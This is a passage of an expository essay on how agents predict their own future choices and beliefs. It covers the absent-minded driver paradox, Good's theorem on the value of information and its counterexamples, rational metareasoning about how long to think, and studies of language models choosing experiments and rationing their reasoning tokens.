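This may describe what it takes to promise sincerely, but the belief is a poor basis for other plans. Suppose she must choose today between ordinary life insurance and a cheaper policy that becomes void if she smokes again. The relapse rate bears on how likely the cheaper policy is to pay out, but her reasons for quitting do not. Professor Procrastinate is in a similar position when she considers what her promise would be worth to the student.

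### The absent-minded driver

The student can forecast on Friday what she will do on Saturday because the two choices are separate. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, devised a case where the present and later choices are hard to separate. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so any rule he adopts will apply at both.

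If he can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, which earns 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he expects

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^{2}=4p-3p^{2}$$

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Over nine typical trips, he takes the first exit three times, gets home twice and ends up at the motel four times, for a total payoff of 12.

On those nine trips he comes to the first exit nine times and to the second six times. When he finds himself at an exit, he therefore gives a probability of 9/15, or 3/5, to its being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider his rule at that point. If he can choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he expects

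$$\tfrac{3}{5}\,(4p-3p^{2})+\tfrac{2}{5}\,(4-3p)$$

This expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 under his original plan. He now wants to change the plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. Yet if he had adopted *p* = 1/3 in the bar, he would have averaged only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that the driver controls only his action at his current exit, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. He assumes that he continues there with probability 2/3, and compares exiting with continuing at his current exit.

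| Action now | Payoff if this is the first exit (probability 3/5) | Payoff if this is the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

According to the formula in Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a driver who expects to continue with probability *q* at the other exit has an expected gain of (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*) from continuing at this one instead of exiting. If *q* is 2/3, as planned, the gain is zero, so he is indifferent and has no reason to leave the plan. No other forecast would be stable. If *q* is lower, he should certainly continue, and if it is higher, he should certainly exit. Either choice would contradict his forecast, since he would reason the same way at both exits. Rabinowicz also finds no serious inconsistency in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003).

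But indifference gives the driver no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than any other, so he still has to take that number from the plan. In a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. In some problems, several rules pass Aumann and colleagues' test, but only one of them is the best plan.

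The driver's valuation of the trip also rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit, even though he was certain he would reach one. In the bar he averages over the nine trips. At an exit he averages over the exits reached, which counts the six longer trips twice and gives 24 points over 15 exits, or 8/5. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the paradox to this way of assigning probabilities and argues that the paradox disappears under the main alternative.

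Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answer that the driver need not take his later behaviour as given. If he changes his mind at this exit, he has some reason to expect that he will do the same at the next one, because it will look identical to him. If he assumes that the rule he picks now will also apply later, the only rule he would never want to change is to exit with probability 5/9. That rule gives an average payoff of about 1.19 per trip, less than the 1.33 from the original plan. It does worse because he considers the rule's effect at the exit still to come but not at the one he may already have passed, where the same rule determined whether he got this far.

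## The value of information and predicting one's own later beliefs

The absent-minded driver learns nothing useful on the road, because both exits look the same to him. Most planners learn as they go, so to predict what they will do later, they have to consider what they might believe by then.

Suppose an agent chooses twice between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays 0.5 each time. The risky one either always pays 1 (with probability 0.4) or always pays 0. An open-loop planner, which fixes both choices in advance, does best by choosing the safe option twice, for a total of 1.0. One risky choice and one safe choice total 0.9 on average, and two risky choices total 0.8.

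A closed-loop planner accounts for how it will respond to what it learns. If it tries the risky option first and gets 1, it will choose that option again, for a total of 2. If it gets 0, it will switch to the safe option, for a total of 0.5. On average, this earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

Both planners have the same information about the options, and the first risky choice has a lower average reward than a safe one. The gain comes entirely from the agent predicting how it will respond to the result. If the agent will respond correctly with probability *r*, trying the risky option first is worth 0.6 + 0.5*r*, which beats playing safe twice only when *r* is above 0.8. An agent that always repeats its first choice out of habit would average 0.8 in total if it started with the risky option, so it should play safe.

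Information is worth more when there is longer to use it. With *n* rounds left, an agent that will respond correctly to what it learns should try the risky option if the chance that it succeeds is above 1/(*n* + 1). This threshold is one half with one round left, one third with two and one eleventh with ten.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

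Suppose the agent can either choose an action *a* now or first make a free observation with possible results *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Write EU(*a*|*e*<sub>*k*</sub>) for the expected utility of the action given result *e*<sub>*k*</sub>. The theorem is

$$\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,\mathrm{EU}(a\mid e_k)\;\le\;\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a\mid e_k)$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of looking first. The right side is at least as large because an agent that looks first could still take the action that is best without the observation after every result, and would then do exactly as well as if it hadn't looked. Taking the best action for each result is worth at least as much as that. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best after every result that might occur.

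In the two-round example, knowing what the risky option yields raises the value of the second choice from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This gain of 0.2 is the value of the information. Getting it gives up 0.1 on average in the first round, because the risky option averages 0.4 and the safe one yields 0.5.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof also relies on premises about the agent. The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, meaning that its new probability for any hypothesis will be its old probability conditional on the result. It must also be certain that it will then choose the best action. Skyrms illustrates failures of these premises with a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and with a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Getting the information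 must also leave the agent's options unchanged. This condition fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it and so uses it up.

### Today's belief and the expected later belief

An agent that will update by Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction on average. After trying the risky option, it will be certain either that the option is good or that it is bad. Its probability that the option is good will therefore be 1 (with probability 0.4) or 0 (with probability 0.6), which averages 0.4, the probability it started with. The same holds for any hypothesis *h*, because the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely each result is, add up to its present one:

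$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,P(h\mid e_k)=P(h)$$

A student who is sure that by Saturday evening she will think, for good reasons, that her essay's third section doesn't work should think so now. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Similarly, a planner's current beliefs should already match the average of the beliefs it might hold later, so that average gives it no new information. To value an observation, the planner has to forecast how widely its later beliefs might spread and what it would do under each of them.

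In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition, the reflection principle. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the agent's probability now and *P*<sub>1</sub> its probability later, then

$$P_0\big(h\mid P_1(h)=r\big)=r$$

An agent that satisfies this treats its later self as an expert. Averaging over the possible values of *r* gives the previous result. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds however the agent's beliefs change, even through a vague glimpse or a sudden thought, provided that the change satisfies reflection and costs nothing, and that the agent then makes the best choice by its new beliefs. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) argues in the other direction: if a way of learning never foreseeably leads to harmful decisions, then today's beliefs must equal the expected later ones, at least when there are finitely many possibilities.

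The principle has exceptions. Ulysses expects to stop believing that the rocks are dangerous once he hears the Sirens, but that gives him no reason to doubt the danger now. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose examples mostly resembled this one. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs subtracts from their expected later belief the amount by which they expect it to be too high.

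In one of Briggs's examples, a magician will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. But he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If you learn today that you will be certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of heads, because he is 90% likely to know and half of his guesses are right.

A harder case concerns a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a groundbreaking discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs holds that she should doubt her hypothesis already if she expects to receive true evidence that isn't misleading and to respond to it correctly. This conflicts with the intuition that she should stand by her hypothesis until evidence against it arrives, but it seems right if she is confident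 that her later doubt will be well founded. She can know that there is probably an objection without knowing its details.

### How much learning a planner foresees

To plan exactly with uncertain beliefs, an agent treats its belief as part of its situation and uses backward induction over every belief it might come to hold. When the unknown is how the environment works, this is called Bayes-adaptive planning, and it is rarely practical. For problems with hidden states, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes an exact method that lists every plan for what to do after each observation. With only two actions and two possible observations, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Discarding useless plans along the way helps, but the problem is still intractable in general.

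Cheaper methods foresee less of their own learning. The table shows how some of them value the first choice in the two-round example.

| Method | What the planner assumes about its beliefs in round two | Safe first | Risky first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | They will be the same as now | 1.0 | 0.9 | Safe |
| QMDP | It will know the truth, whatever it does now | 1.2 | 1.1 | Safe |
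| One-step lookahead | They will reflect the next result | 1.0 | 1.1 | Risky |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | They will reflect every result so far | 1.0 | 1.1 | Risky |

Certainty equivalence means planning as if the current best estimate were correct. The planner updates its estimate when results come in, but its plans don't account for future updates, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

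QMDP calculates what each action would be worth if the agent could see the hidden facts, and averages these values over its current beliefs. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) says this assumes that uncertainty "will magically disappear after the next action". The planner therefore never gives up reward to gain information, because it expects to have that information one step later anyway. In the example, it plays safe and expects 1.2 in total. In the second round it knows no more than before, so it plays safe again and ends up with 1.0. It would make the same mistake however many rounds were left, much as a naive planner always expects to do the chore next week. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the QMDP value is never below the true optimum.

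Planners that search by simulation can make the opposite mistake and undervalue information. Information is useful only to an agent that acts on it, so a planner that assumed random play afterwards would give it no value. In the example, a random second choice is worth 0.45 whether or not the agent knows the risky option's payoff. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes a related weakness in POMCP, a planner that estimates the value of actions from simulated futures. A simulation shows the benefit of gathering information only if the right actions happen to follow. POMCP runs few simulations of information-gathering actions because they delay the reward. With unlimited time, it would find the right values.

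One-step lookahead gets the two-round example right because only one result can matter there. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show how it goes wrong when there is more to learn. An agent has an open box worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2 and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. The agent finally keeps the contents of one box. If it could open only one more box, it should choose the first, which has an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for the second. One-step lookahead therefore opens the first box, then the second if the first is empty, and earns 11.3 on average. Starting with the second box, and opening the first only if the second is empty, earns 11.4. In other examples, the gap between one-step lookahead and the best policy can be arbitrarily large.

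The best order comes from the Gittins index, which for a closed box is the sure payoff *g* at which opening the box would be just worth its cost. For the first box, ½(14 − *g*) = 1, so *g* is 12. For the second, ⅕(18 − *g*) = 1, so *g* is 13, and the agent should open it first. Scully and Terenin state the general theorem that, if the options are independent and only the chosen one changes, a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks an option with the highest index.

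For a risky option that always pays 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise always pays 0, the index per round is

$$g=\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

where γ is the discount factor. With *p* = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the index is about 0.87. An agent with an endless series of rounds should try the risky option even if the safe one pays 0.86 each time.

With the index, the agent only has to work out when it would give up on each option, without predicting which option it would turn to next. The theorem doesn't hold when one option's result is evidence about another, or when the agent can take a box without opening it first, although index policies often still do well.

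Some agents explore well without forecasting their own beliefs. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. In the two-round example, it tries the risky option first with probability 0.4 and earns 1.016 on average, slightly more than playing safe twice. With more rounds, it soon learns what the risky option yields, since the chance of not having tried that option after ten rounds is 0.6%. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method is widely used because it takes little computation.

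Thompson sampling fails in some cases because it doesn't look ahead. Given the same beliefs, it is as likely to experiment in the last round as in the first. If the agent could pay a small fee to learn what the risky option pays, it would never do so, because paying the fee isn't the best action under either hypothesis. Exploring by accident is enough when useful actions are also informative, but an action whose only benefit is information has to be chosen for its effect on later decisions.

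### When an agent does better not to look

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases in which an agent updates and chooses correctly but should still refuse free information. In the simplest, a reader would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who did it. In another, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence, and has put $1 in that box. You can read a note that says where the dollar is, but you are only 90% confident that it is right. If you read the note, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents, whereas you are certain to get the dollar if you ignore it.

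Followers of evidential decision theory, who judge an action by what it would be evidence for, may also refuse free information. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a transparent box containing $1,000. Skyrms considers an evidential decision theorist who may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so he refuses to look.

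Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Finding out the answer before you act is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

Other exceptions involve agents that will use the information badly by their present standards. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, the agent might value a gamble by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible increase, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, a safe option pays 0.8, and a free test predicts the gamble's result with 90% accuracy. Without the test, the agent takes the safe option. After a favourable test result, it would value the gamble at 0.9² = 0.81 and take it. Taking the test therefore gives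 it a 45% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 0.8 and a 5% chance of 0. Beforehand, the agent values these prospects at 0.95² × 0.8 + 0.45² × 0.2, or about 0.76. This is less than the 0.8 it can get without the test, so it refuses the test, even though taking it would raise the average payoff to 0.85.

Free information can also lead an agent with imprecise probabilities to refuse a bet it now considers good. Suppose the agent gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, but has no idea how likely it is that a stranger is left-handed. It would pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands heads. Someone then tells it whether "the coin landed heads" and "the stranger is left-handed" are both true, or both false, without saying which, or that only one of them is true. If the two claims match, heads is now as likely as the stranger being left-handed. If they differ, heads is as likely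 as the stranger not being left-handed. Either way, the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that judges bets by the lowest expected value its probabilities allow would then refuse the ticket, and it can foresee this. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under plausible decision theories, though they note that the result depends on how such an agent treats sequences of choices.

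In 2000, the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that people with present bias can benefit from deliberate ignorance. Suppose a treat will give someone 1 unit of pleasure tomorrow and do either 1.5 or 3 units of harm later, with equal chances. Today she would rather not have it in either case, but tomorrow she will count later harm at half its size. If she doesn't know which harm to expect, the average of 2.25 will feel like 1.125, and she will leave the treat alone. If she learns that the harm is 1.5, it will feel like 0.75, and she will eat the treat. A sophisticated planner predicts this and avoids finding out. A naive planner sees no reason to avoid finding out, because she expects to resist either way.

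### How well language models choose experiments

Research largely consists of spending resources to get information, and an experiment is worth running only if its result could change what the researcher does next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well language models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The tested model designed each experiment and interpreted the result. A fixed coding agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

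Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task was the baseline. If a model needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier was 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

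This is strong evidence that current models can choose experiments efficiently, but the tasks favoured planners that look only a little way ahead. Scoring was quick and had little noise, so a model could learn a lot by trying one change after another. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not faced the harder version.

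Models were also worse than the experts at judging how much a result should change their beliefs. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Good's theorem assumes that the researcher updates correctly, and one who mistakes noise for progress can end up worse off by running an extra experiment.

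A separate test asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Such forecasts help a researcher skip experiments with predictable results. They don't show whether a model can predict what it would do after a surprising result.

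A version of Opus 5.0 came closest to this in the study. It had to keep thinking while it waited for results, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment early, which amounts to planning its response to evidence. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, and the modified version also searched the literature much more widely.

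## Deciding how long to think

An agent can value a thought much as it values an observation. Thinking adds no new information about the world and only works out what follows from what the agent already knows, but it takes time and can change what the agent does. I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could use the value of further thinking to control its search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) turned the idea into a general theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason.

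Suppose an agent knows that option A is worth 10 and estimates that option B is worth 8. A minute's calculation would show that B is worth either 14, with probability 1/4, or 6, with probability 3/4. Without the calculation, the agent takes A and gets 10. If it does the calculation, it takes B one time in four and A otherwise, which averages 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11. The calculation is worth 1, so the agent should do it if spending the minute loses less than that. A calculation that would show that B is worth 9.5 or 6.5 is worth nothing, because the agent would take A either way.

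The general formula, as De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give it, is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

VOC stands for the value of computation, *b* is the agent's current belief, *b′* is its belief after computation *c*, and *U*(*a*) is the utility of action *a*. To use the formula, the agent needs to know how its own estimates tend to change when it thinks more.

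### Thoughts that only pay off together

The formula assumes that the agent acts right after one computation, so it can undervalue computations that are useful only together. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is estimated at 8, and two separate calculations will each move B's estimate up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. After one calculation, B's estimate is 9.5 or 6.5. The agent takes A either way, so the formula gives each calculation a value of zero. After both, B's estimate is 11 a quarter of the time, and choosing B then gains 1 over A, so the two calculations together are worth 0.25.

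An agent that foresees this needn't commit to both calculations. If the first lowers B to 6.5, the second can't raise it above 8, so the agent should stop. It then does 1.5 calculations on average, and should start if each subtracts less than 1/6 from the payoff. If it had to commit to both in advance, that limit would be 1/8.

The first calculation is worth doing only if the agent goes on to the second. Suppose each calculation subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, and the agent continues after a promising first result with probability *r*. Starting is then worth 0.2*r* − 0.1, so an agent that would stop there more than half the time shouldn't start. An agent may therefore have to predict its later thinking to work out what a calculation is worth.

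The myopic rule values each computation as if it were the last. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that whenever this rule favours thinking further, the optimal policy does too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the assumption behind the rule "untenable in general". Even so, their Othello program, which relied on it, easily beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined far fewer positions.

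### Thinking as a series of decisions

*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the myopic assumption by defining the value of a computation as the gain from doing it and then continuing optimally. To work out what continuing optimally means, Hay and colleagues treat thinking as a decision problem of its own, the metalevel decision process. Its situations are the results of the computations so far. In each one, the agent can pay *c* for another computation, or stop and take the option that looks best. If μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the expected utility of option *i* given results *s*, a policy π for thinking has the value

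$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N)-cN\Big]$$

where *N* is the number of further computations and *S<sub>N</sub>* is the results the agent has when it stops.

On average, an optimal reasoner does no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If perfect information would be worth 1 and each computation subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility, the limit is ten. But a single run can go on much longer. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, and for some values of *c* it should continue until successes and failures differ by two. Whenever they are equal, its beliefs are the same as when it started, so it should continue. It can therefore use up more utility than the decision was worth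 without making a mistake at any step.

Deciding what to think about first is also hard. The Gittins index doesn't settle the order, because an agent can take an option it hasn't examined. Suppose option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either lowers the agent's net value by 0.2. If the agent also has a sure option worth 0, it should examine A first, but if the sure option is worth 1, it should start with B. No index computed for each option separately can give both orders.

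Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. It would value the two calculations about B correctly. In simulations with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the myopic policy, which soon reached points where no single computation could change its choice.

A program that plays a whole game also has to save time for later moves. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to stop simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and to save the unused simulations for later. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. In principle, the threshold should be the value of a simulation at a later move, which the program could determine only by forecasting its own later computation. Hay and colleagues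 instead used a constant, which they chose by playing trial games.

### The regress, and ways to stop it

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick a sum, or first choose a method for working it out, or first choose a way of choosing methods, and so on. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this Hamlet's problem and ends the regress by accepting a less than optimal choice at the top level.

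An agent may do better to accept some needless thinking than to work out beforehand whether thinking will help. Suppose thinking lowers utility by 0.4, but raises it by 1 in half of the agent's decisions and by nothing in the rest. An agent that always thinks gains 0.1 per decision on average. If it could tell the two kinds of decision apart without effort, it would gain 0.3. Telling them apart is therefore worth at most 0.2 per decision, and if the effort lowers utility by more than that, the agent should think every time.

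Economists and philosophers have also looked for a principled place to stop deliberating. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) shows that continuing the regress beyond every finite level leads to a model in which the agent picks the best of its options as it perceives them. Thorstad doubts that such a model describes the problem limited agents face. He proposes judging each level separately, so someone can decide rationally how to deliberate and still act irrationally. At high levels, the rational choice may be not to deliberate at all, which explains why a person can stop but doesn't give her a rule for when to do so.

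*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* moves the problem to the designer. It points out that choosing the best deliberation may be extremely expensive, and asks instead for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. The designer, or a training process, compares whole programs in advance, and the agent doesn't have to justify each thought. The rules differ in what they need to know about the reasoner:

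| Rule for stopping | What it needs to know about the reasoner |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | How every computation could change its estimates, and what it would compute next in each case |
| Blinkered policy | How a series of computations about one option could change its estimate of that option |
| Myopic rule | How the next computation could change its estimates |
| Learned rule | How much thinking has helped on similar problems |
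| Fixed limit | Nothing during use, though whoever sets the limit should know how results improve with thinking time |

Lieder and Griffiths argue in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* that people learn to predict how well each of their mental strategies will perform, and use the one with the best balance of benefit against time and effort. This requires a self-model, but the model can be as coarse as one estimate per strategy for each kind of problem.

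### How people ration their planning

To observe planning, cognitive scientists had people guide a spider through a web in three moves. Each spot on the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and participants could click a spot to reveal its value before moving. Each click caused a three-second delay, so clicks represented thoughts. Participants earned about 0.9 points less per round than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking.

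The optimal policy predicted people's clicks far better than the myopic rule did. Participants also adapted to the task, tending to look first at the ends of the paths when the largest gains and losses lay there. They departed from the optimal policy mainly in their bias towards planning forwards from the start, even when that had no advantage.

These results do not show that people predict their own later thoughts. In the first experiment, simple rules that keep exploring the most promising path came close to the optimal trade-off between points and clicks. Such rules best described 41 of the 95 participants, while the optimal policy best described 45.

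*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from more than 12 million online chess games. Russek and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking in each position by how much better a chess engine's move was after a deep search than after a shallow one. Players thought longer in positions where the benefit was larger, and this relationship was stronger among better players. Russek and colleagues note that the theory doesn't assume people explicitly weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes. A trained feel for critical positions could produce the same pattern.

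### Training language models to ration their reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) adds time and expense. De Sabbata and colleagues based a training reward on the value of computation. The reward is the amount by which a chain of reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. The model writes four chains for each question and trains on those that score above average. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way averaged 146 tokens per chain, compared with 215 under a method that rewards only correct answers, with no loss of accuracy.

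Later methods adjust the pressure to be brief. *Learning When to Think* (2026) objects that a uniform length penalty pushes easy and hard questions to be equally short. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, make the penalty depend on how often the original model solved each problem. A correct answer earns a bonus, and if the model reasons first, it gets only a fraction of that bonus:

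$$\lambda=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,T}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens used, τ is the original model's average for the problem, and α is 0.9 times its success rate. On a problem that the original model always solved, halving the usual length raises the fraction from 0.41 to 0.64. On a problem that it solved a tenth of the time, the same cut raises the fraction only from 0.91 to 0.96, so the model gains little by shortening its reasoning.

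Shim and colleagues compared several small models on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and GSM-Plus, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of problems each model solved within three attempts and its average number of tokens per response.

| Model | AIME 2024 solved | Tokens | GSM-Plus solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (R1-Distill-Qwen) | 46.0% | 14,195 | 79.4% | 590 |
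| ThinkPrune | 46.0% | 6,236 | 81.8% | 609 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7% | 5,806 | 83.6% | 716 |
| LC-R1 | 36.0% | 7,972 | 79.0% | 546 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 | 85.7% | 1,052 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 58.0% | 8,473 | 85.4% | 1,358 |

ThinkPrune, which lowers a length limit in stages, used 56% fewer tokens than the original model on the competition problems and solved just as many. When2Think used 28% fewer and solved more. But DeepScaleR-Preview, which was trained on the same problems without adjusting for difficulty, did at least as well on AIME with fewer tokens. Much of When2Think's improvement there may therefore come from extra training in mathematics. On the easy problems, its responses became much longer.

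Savings can be larger on other tasks. In *AdaptR1* (2026), a model that answers questions by looking up several facts cut its average thinking from 102 tokens to 31, and its answers improved slightly.

Training a model to choose whether to think can easily go wrong, because the choice may depend on a single token at the start. If one mode, thinking or not thinking, earns slightly more reward, the model samples it more often, training reinforces it more, and the other mode soon disappears. The model in *AdaThinking-E* (2026) initially stopped thinking altogether, however complex the question. Shim and colleagues avoid this by forcing each mode in half of the training attempts.

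### Forecasting the benefit or following a habit

These rewards arrive only after the model has finished, so training never requires it to forecast how much more thinking would help. It could still learn to forecast this, or it could learn to write more when a problem looks hard.

Before a model starts reasoning, its internal activity already carries information about how long the reasoning will be. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a linear predictor to estimate how many tokens a model would use from its internal activity just after it had read a mathematics question. The predictions correlated with the actual numbers at above 0.8. The researchers also found a direction in this activity that separates hard questions from easy ones. Shifting the activity along this direction made the reasoning longer, and shifting it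 the opposite way made it shorter, partly by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning.

So the model has something like an estimate of length in advance, perhaps only a rough one, and it affects what the model does. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds no precise overall plan early in the reasoning, and warns that a predictor can pick up something simpler, such as the length of the input, which in one of its tasks is typically proportional to the length of the reasoning. Estimating length or difficulty is also different from predicting how much thinking will help, since thinking gains nothing on a problem that is too difficult for the model to solve.

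In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question had a visible point value, and all the questions in an exam shared one token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and the point values had almost no influence on them. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of their reasoning went to questions that the same model got wrong even with a large budget for that question alone.

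Harder questions did get more tokens, but the correlation fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with twenty, when rationing mattered most. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they are inside a question and don't anticipate it. Telling them to plan their budget led most of them to attempt more questions, but not to favour the valuable ones. With twenty questions, every model scored lower than when it answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget. (Separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with each other.)

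A habit can work well on single questions, because the model gives up the same amount each time it uses a token. In an exam, what it gives up depends on how useful that token would be on the remaining questions, just as a Go program gives up more by running simulations now if later moves will need them. A habit learned on one question at a time doesn't take this into account.

*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict explicitly, before starting a problem, how much reasoning it will take, and to decide whether it is worth attempting. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to spread a fixed reasoning budget over a series of problems. In mathematics, this improved scores by up to 417% over the best rival method with the same underlying model. An improvement that large is possible only if the rival earned less than a fifth of the available marks.

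## Planning as inference and sequence models that predict their own actions

A planner can also choose an action by assuming that it will succeed and predicting which action it would then most likely have taken. Suppose a student asks for an extension on half of her essays and, when she has an extension, revises one time in three. She needs 65 marks for a scholarship, and she gets them exactly when she asks for an extension and then revises. If we assume she got the marks, we can infer that she did both. A program that copied only her successes would therefore do both every time, although she does both on only one essay in six.

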